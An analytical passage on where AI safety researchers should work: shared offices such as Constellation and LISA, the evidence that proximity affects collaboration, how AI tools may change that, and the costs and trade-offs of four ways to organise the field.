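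But admission rules can undermine that promise. LISA chooses residents for research competence, agreement with its mission and "cultural fit", and asks for references from MATS mentors, among others. Constellation's *General Hosting & Visitors* reserves ongoing access for established people in its network whose work closely matches its mission. For its grants, FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by experts, because it has little capacity to evaluate others.

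An AI safety office has to ask whether applicants work on AI safety, and references help it avoid admitting poor researchers. Screening for "cultural fit" is harder to defend, because it selects for similarity that the work doesn't require.

### Should the field gather in the Bay Area?

Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that Constellation has the highest density of AI safety talent in the world. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research institute Epoch AI, praises the discussions that start at its lunches. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra, where they began a scenario that became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. They later co-founded an organisation.

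These statements come from Constellation's own website, and the people who made them had chosen to work there. Bhatt's career is better evidence than his remark about density. He says his mentor at Astra, Buck Shlegeris, taught him a lot about doing good research, and he now runs a team at Redwood. This fits the finding that junior people learn most from having senior colleagues nearby.

Fox and colleagues argue for a second centre in London. Many talented people can't or won't move to the Bay Area because of visas, partners, family or culture. British immigration rules are easier for researchers, and the British government has shown interest in AI safety. Even if Berkeley is the better place to work, a London office could be worthwhile for people who would otherwise leave the field.

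They add that researchers and policymakers in London are all within 30 minutes of one another. That makes meetings easy to arrange, but people half an hour apart rarely meet by chance. The same is true in the Bay Area, where Constellation and FAR.Labs are in Berkeley, while OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered across the bay in San Francisco. A researcher who moves to the region but works at home gets access to jobs and events but misses the lunches that Sevilla describes.

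The arguments for Constellation are mostly about a building, and the evidence for them comes from studies of rooms, floors and campuses. An argument for moving the whole field to the Bay Area needs evidence about cities. The best-known study of that kind looked at inventors in large clusters, and its main checks no longer show a statistically significant causal effect.

### Do these researchers need help finding each other?

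Established AI safety researchers can easily find each other because the field is small, they post their work on the same forums, and they attend the same workshops. At Jussieu, labs that did similar work did not detectably gain from becoming neighbours, though that estimate was imprecise. By this reasoning, an office full of people who already know each other will lead to few collaborations that would not have happened anyway.

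If proximity helps mainly by letting people find each other, newcomers and outsiders should gain more from a desk at Constellation than somebody who has worked there for three years. For example, a statistician who wrote one of the 804 safety papers from 2026 with no link to the listed organisations may not know who in Berkeley would want to work with her, and they may not know she exists.

These researchers have little need to be in one place to use equipment. A chemist may have to go to the building that has the spectrometer, but most technical AI safety research needs only computing power, which people can rent and use from anywhere. Some of it also requires access to models that a company has not released, but that access depends more on the researcher's employer than on distance. Researchers have more reason to meet in person when results are sensitive. Fox and colleagues mention security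 as a reason ordinary office space is unsuitable for some conversations, and people may be unwilling to put such matters in an email.

### Distance in AI research

Studies of AI research as a whole support the idea that existing ties reduce the importance of distance. Mohammadmahdi Toobaee and colleagues, in *Proximity Matters*, used 45,738 AI publications by 153,720 authors to predict who would write together in a two-year period from their work in the previous three years. They measured how closely two authors were connected through other people:

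N(i,j) = sum over all k of g(i,k) × g(j,k) / n(k)

Here g(i,k) is the number of papers that authors i and k wrote together, and n(k) is the total number that k wrote. Suppose Ana has written three papers with Ben, Chloe has written two with him, and Ben has written six in all. Ana and Chloe score 3 × 2 / 6 = 1. If Ben had written 60 papers, Ana and Chloe would score only 0.1, because someone that prolific connects many people.

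The researchers report that a 10% increase in distance lowers the chance of collaboration by 3% to 7%. In their worldwide model, the effect of distance on the odds of writing together is:

odds ∝ distance^(−0.40 + 0.43 × ln(1 + N))

The 1 is an assumption, but the study must have added something to scores of zero before taking logarithms. Under this assumption, doubling the distance lowers the odds by 24% for two authors with no coauthor in common, but by only 7% for a pair like Ana and Chloe. The effect disappears at a score of about 1.5.

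The model's estimate of how well connections make up for distance is probably too high. If three people write a single paper together and the third has written nothing else, the other two get a score of 1 through that person. Some high scores therefore belong to teams that keep publishing together. The model also has no term for sharing an employer. In the Canadian data, three-quarters of collaborations were between authors less than 7 kilometres apart, many of whom must have been colleagues, so part of the apparent effect of distance comes from working for the same university.

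Similar research topics predicted collaboration better than distance, prior connections or anything else in the study's machine-learning models. Among AI researchers in Germany, social ties and shared topics also predict joint papers better than the distance between cities. A funder who wants two AI safety researchers to work together might have more success introducing them through a mutual coauthor, or paying for a project that interests both, than moving one of them.

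### What if AI does part of the research?

Nearly all the evidence on proximity dates from before AI systems could do much research. techUK's *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises that report's account of AI agents that review literature, propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse data. In a small example from this field, the team that counted conference papers had a language model classify all 55,794 of them, which would have taken a person about 930 hours, or 23 working weeks, at one minute per abstract.

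Nobody seems to have tested how AI changes the value of proximity, so what follows is inference. Finding a collaborator should get easier, because an AI system can read every paper in the field and point a researcher in Berkeley to a statistician in Seoul. But it can't report what people haven't written down, such as an experiment that failed last week, and it may be bad at predicting whether the two would get on.

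Researchers will also need fewer partners for routine work. Someone who used to recruit a coauthor to write code or run an analysis can now give the task to an AI agent. Joint papers could become rarer even if colleagues teach each other as much as before, which would make coauthorship a worse measure of what an office achieves.

An AI agent can review a beginner's code at any hour, so some of the feedback that junior engineers got from teammates no longer depends on where they sit. That could spare senior researchers some of the work that made them less productive when they sat near their teams. But a beginner also has to learn which problems are worth a year of work and when to distrust a good result, and she may learn less of this if she stops asking the people sitting near her.

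AI could also make it harder to keep groups independent. Teams in different cities that ask the same model for hypotheses may get nearly the same list. They would then converge even without sharing an office, a forum or a funder.

Faster projects may make being together more valuable. A team that finishes a project in one month instead of six has to come up with a new project 12 times a year instead of twice. In experiments, pairs on video calls thought of fewer ideas than pairs in the same room, though they were no worse at choosing among them. A team that meets in person every three months would have to do most of its brainstorming by video.

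### Four ways to arrange the field

A funder could pay for one large hub, several smaller hubs, a mixed office where some residents rotate, or regular meetings of people who work where they already live. No study has compared these arrangements for AI safety, so the entries below are inferences from evidence on other fields.

| | One large hub | Several hubs | Mixed office with rotating residents | Dispersed field that meets regularly |
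|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting new people | Easy for anyone who can move there | Easy within each city, and open to more people | Most new contacts per desk, but short ones | A few days a year, open to nearly everyone |
| Mentoring | Strong, with the widest choice of mentors | Strong where senior people are present | Good for skills that take months to learn | Weak between meetings |
| Homophily | High if people join by referral | Lower if hubs recruit differently | Low if outsiders get reserved places | Depends on who gets invited |
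| Convergence | Fastest | Slower if leaders and funders differ | Moderate, as newcomers bring other views | Slowest, though forums still spread opinions |
| Cost | One lease, but many people must relocate | Several leases and sets of staff | One lease, plus travel and housing | Flights and venues, plus desks at home |

The main advantage of one large hub is the choice of mentors. If eight researchers are willing to mentor people in AI control, a beginner at a single hub can look among all eight for one who suits her, but if the field splits into four hubs, she may find only two nearby, or none. Size adds less to everyday contact. Colleagues influence each other mostly within 20 or 30 metres, so an office of 300 people works more like a dozen small offices with a shared kitchen. If managers seat beginners on a different floor from their mentors, they could lose much of the hub's benefit.

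Having several hubs reaches people who can't move to Berkeley, but it protects against researchers agreeing too early only if the hubs differ. Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London both take money from Open Philanthropy, MATS participants have worked at LISA, and LISA's founders planned to strengthen its links with Constellation. These connections help people find jobs and collaborators, but they make LISA a weaker check on opinions in Berkeley. A hub inside a university department, with its own source of money, would be more independent.

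A second hub also costs a lot. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* records a grant of £640,000 over two years for LISA's shared office. Longterm Wiki's *London Initiative for Safe AI* lists two more Open Philanthropy grants, £563,600 for general support and £1,268,000 in 2025, which bring the total to about £2.5 million. AISI's Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams around the world, or about £450,000 each, so £2.5 million would fund five or six such teams.

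**A mixed office with rotating residents** lets more people meet without adding desks. An office with 40 permanent residents contains 780 pairs of people. If it instead keeps 20 permanent residents and gives the other 20 desks to new visitors every three months, it hosts 80 visitors a year, and 2,550 pairs share the building at some point: 190 among the permanent residents, 760 among visitors who overlap, and 1,600 between the two groups. That is more than three times as many pairs, but nearly all of them have only three months together. Neighbouring labs at Jussieu took at least two years to publish more together, so the extra pairs will be worth having only if they can keep working together at a distance.

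Existing offices do some of this. Constellation hosts visiting fellows for three to six months, and FAR.Labs hosts visitors for free for up to four weeks. Mox, a community space in San Francisco, has a guest programme for people from other AI safety organisations. But Constellation's fellowship is for full-time AI safety researchers, and Mox's guests also work in the field already. To reach potential collaborators whom safety researchers would otherwise struggle to find, an office would have to reserve desks for people it doesn't know, such as researchers who have published conference papers but have no link to the field's organisations, or ethics researchers who work on a related problem. It should probably invite several at once, since a lone outsider is easily left out of conversations.

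The office could also check whether its visitors' opinions were converging. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked AI safety researchers a standard list of questions, including whether there will be human-level AI and what the first such system will look like. An office could ask visitors similar questions when they arrive and again when they leave. If it also asked applicants it had turned down over the same period, it could separate the effect of the office from changes in opinion across the field.

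Doing without an office would save the rent, but that may be a small part of what such a programme costs. An Astra fellow in empirical research receives $8,400 a month, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $117,000 over five months. A funder would have to pay most of that wherever the fellow worked.

**AI safety researchers are dispersed but meet regularly.** FAR.AI's *From Discovery to Deployment* lists alignment workshops for 2026 in London, Seoul and the Bay Area. Holding them on different continents lets different people attend without a long flight or a difficult visa. But the London workshop lasted only two days, while biologists spend a week together at a Gordon conference.

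Regular meetings can cost as much as an office. Open Philanthropy's first grant for LISA's office came to about $410,000 a year. If each trip costs $2,500 for flights, a hotel and a share of the venue, that money would send around 55 people to three meetings a year. They would spend perhaps nine days a year together, while people in an office could see each other on more than 200. Nine days may be plenty for established researchers who mainly want to hear what others are doing. A beginner would need more, such as weekly calls with a mentor and a few months in that mentor's office.
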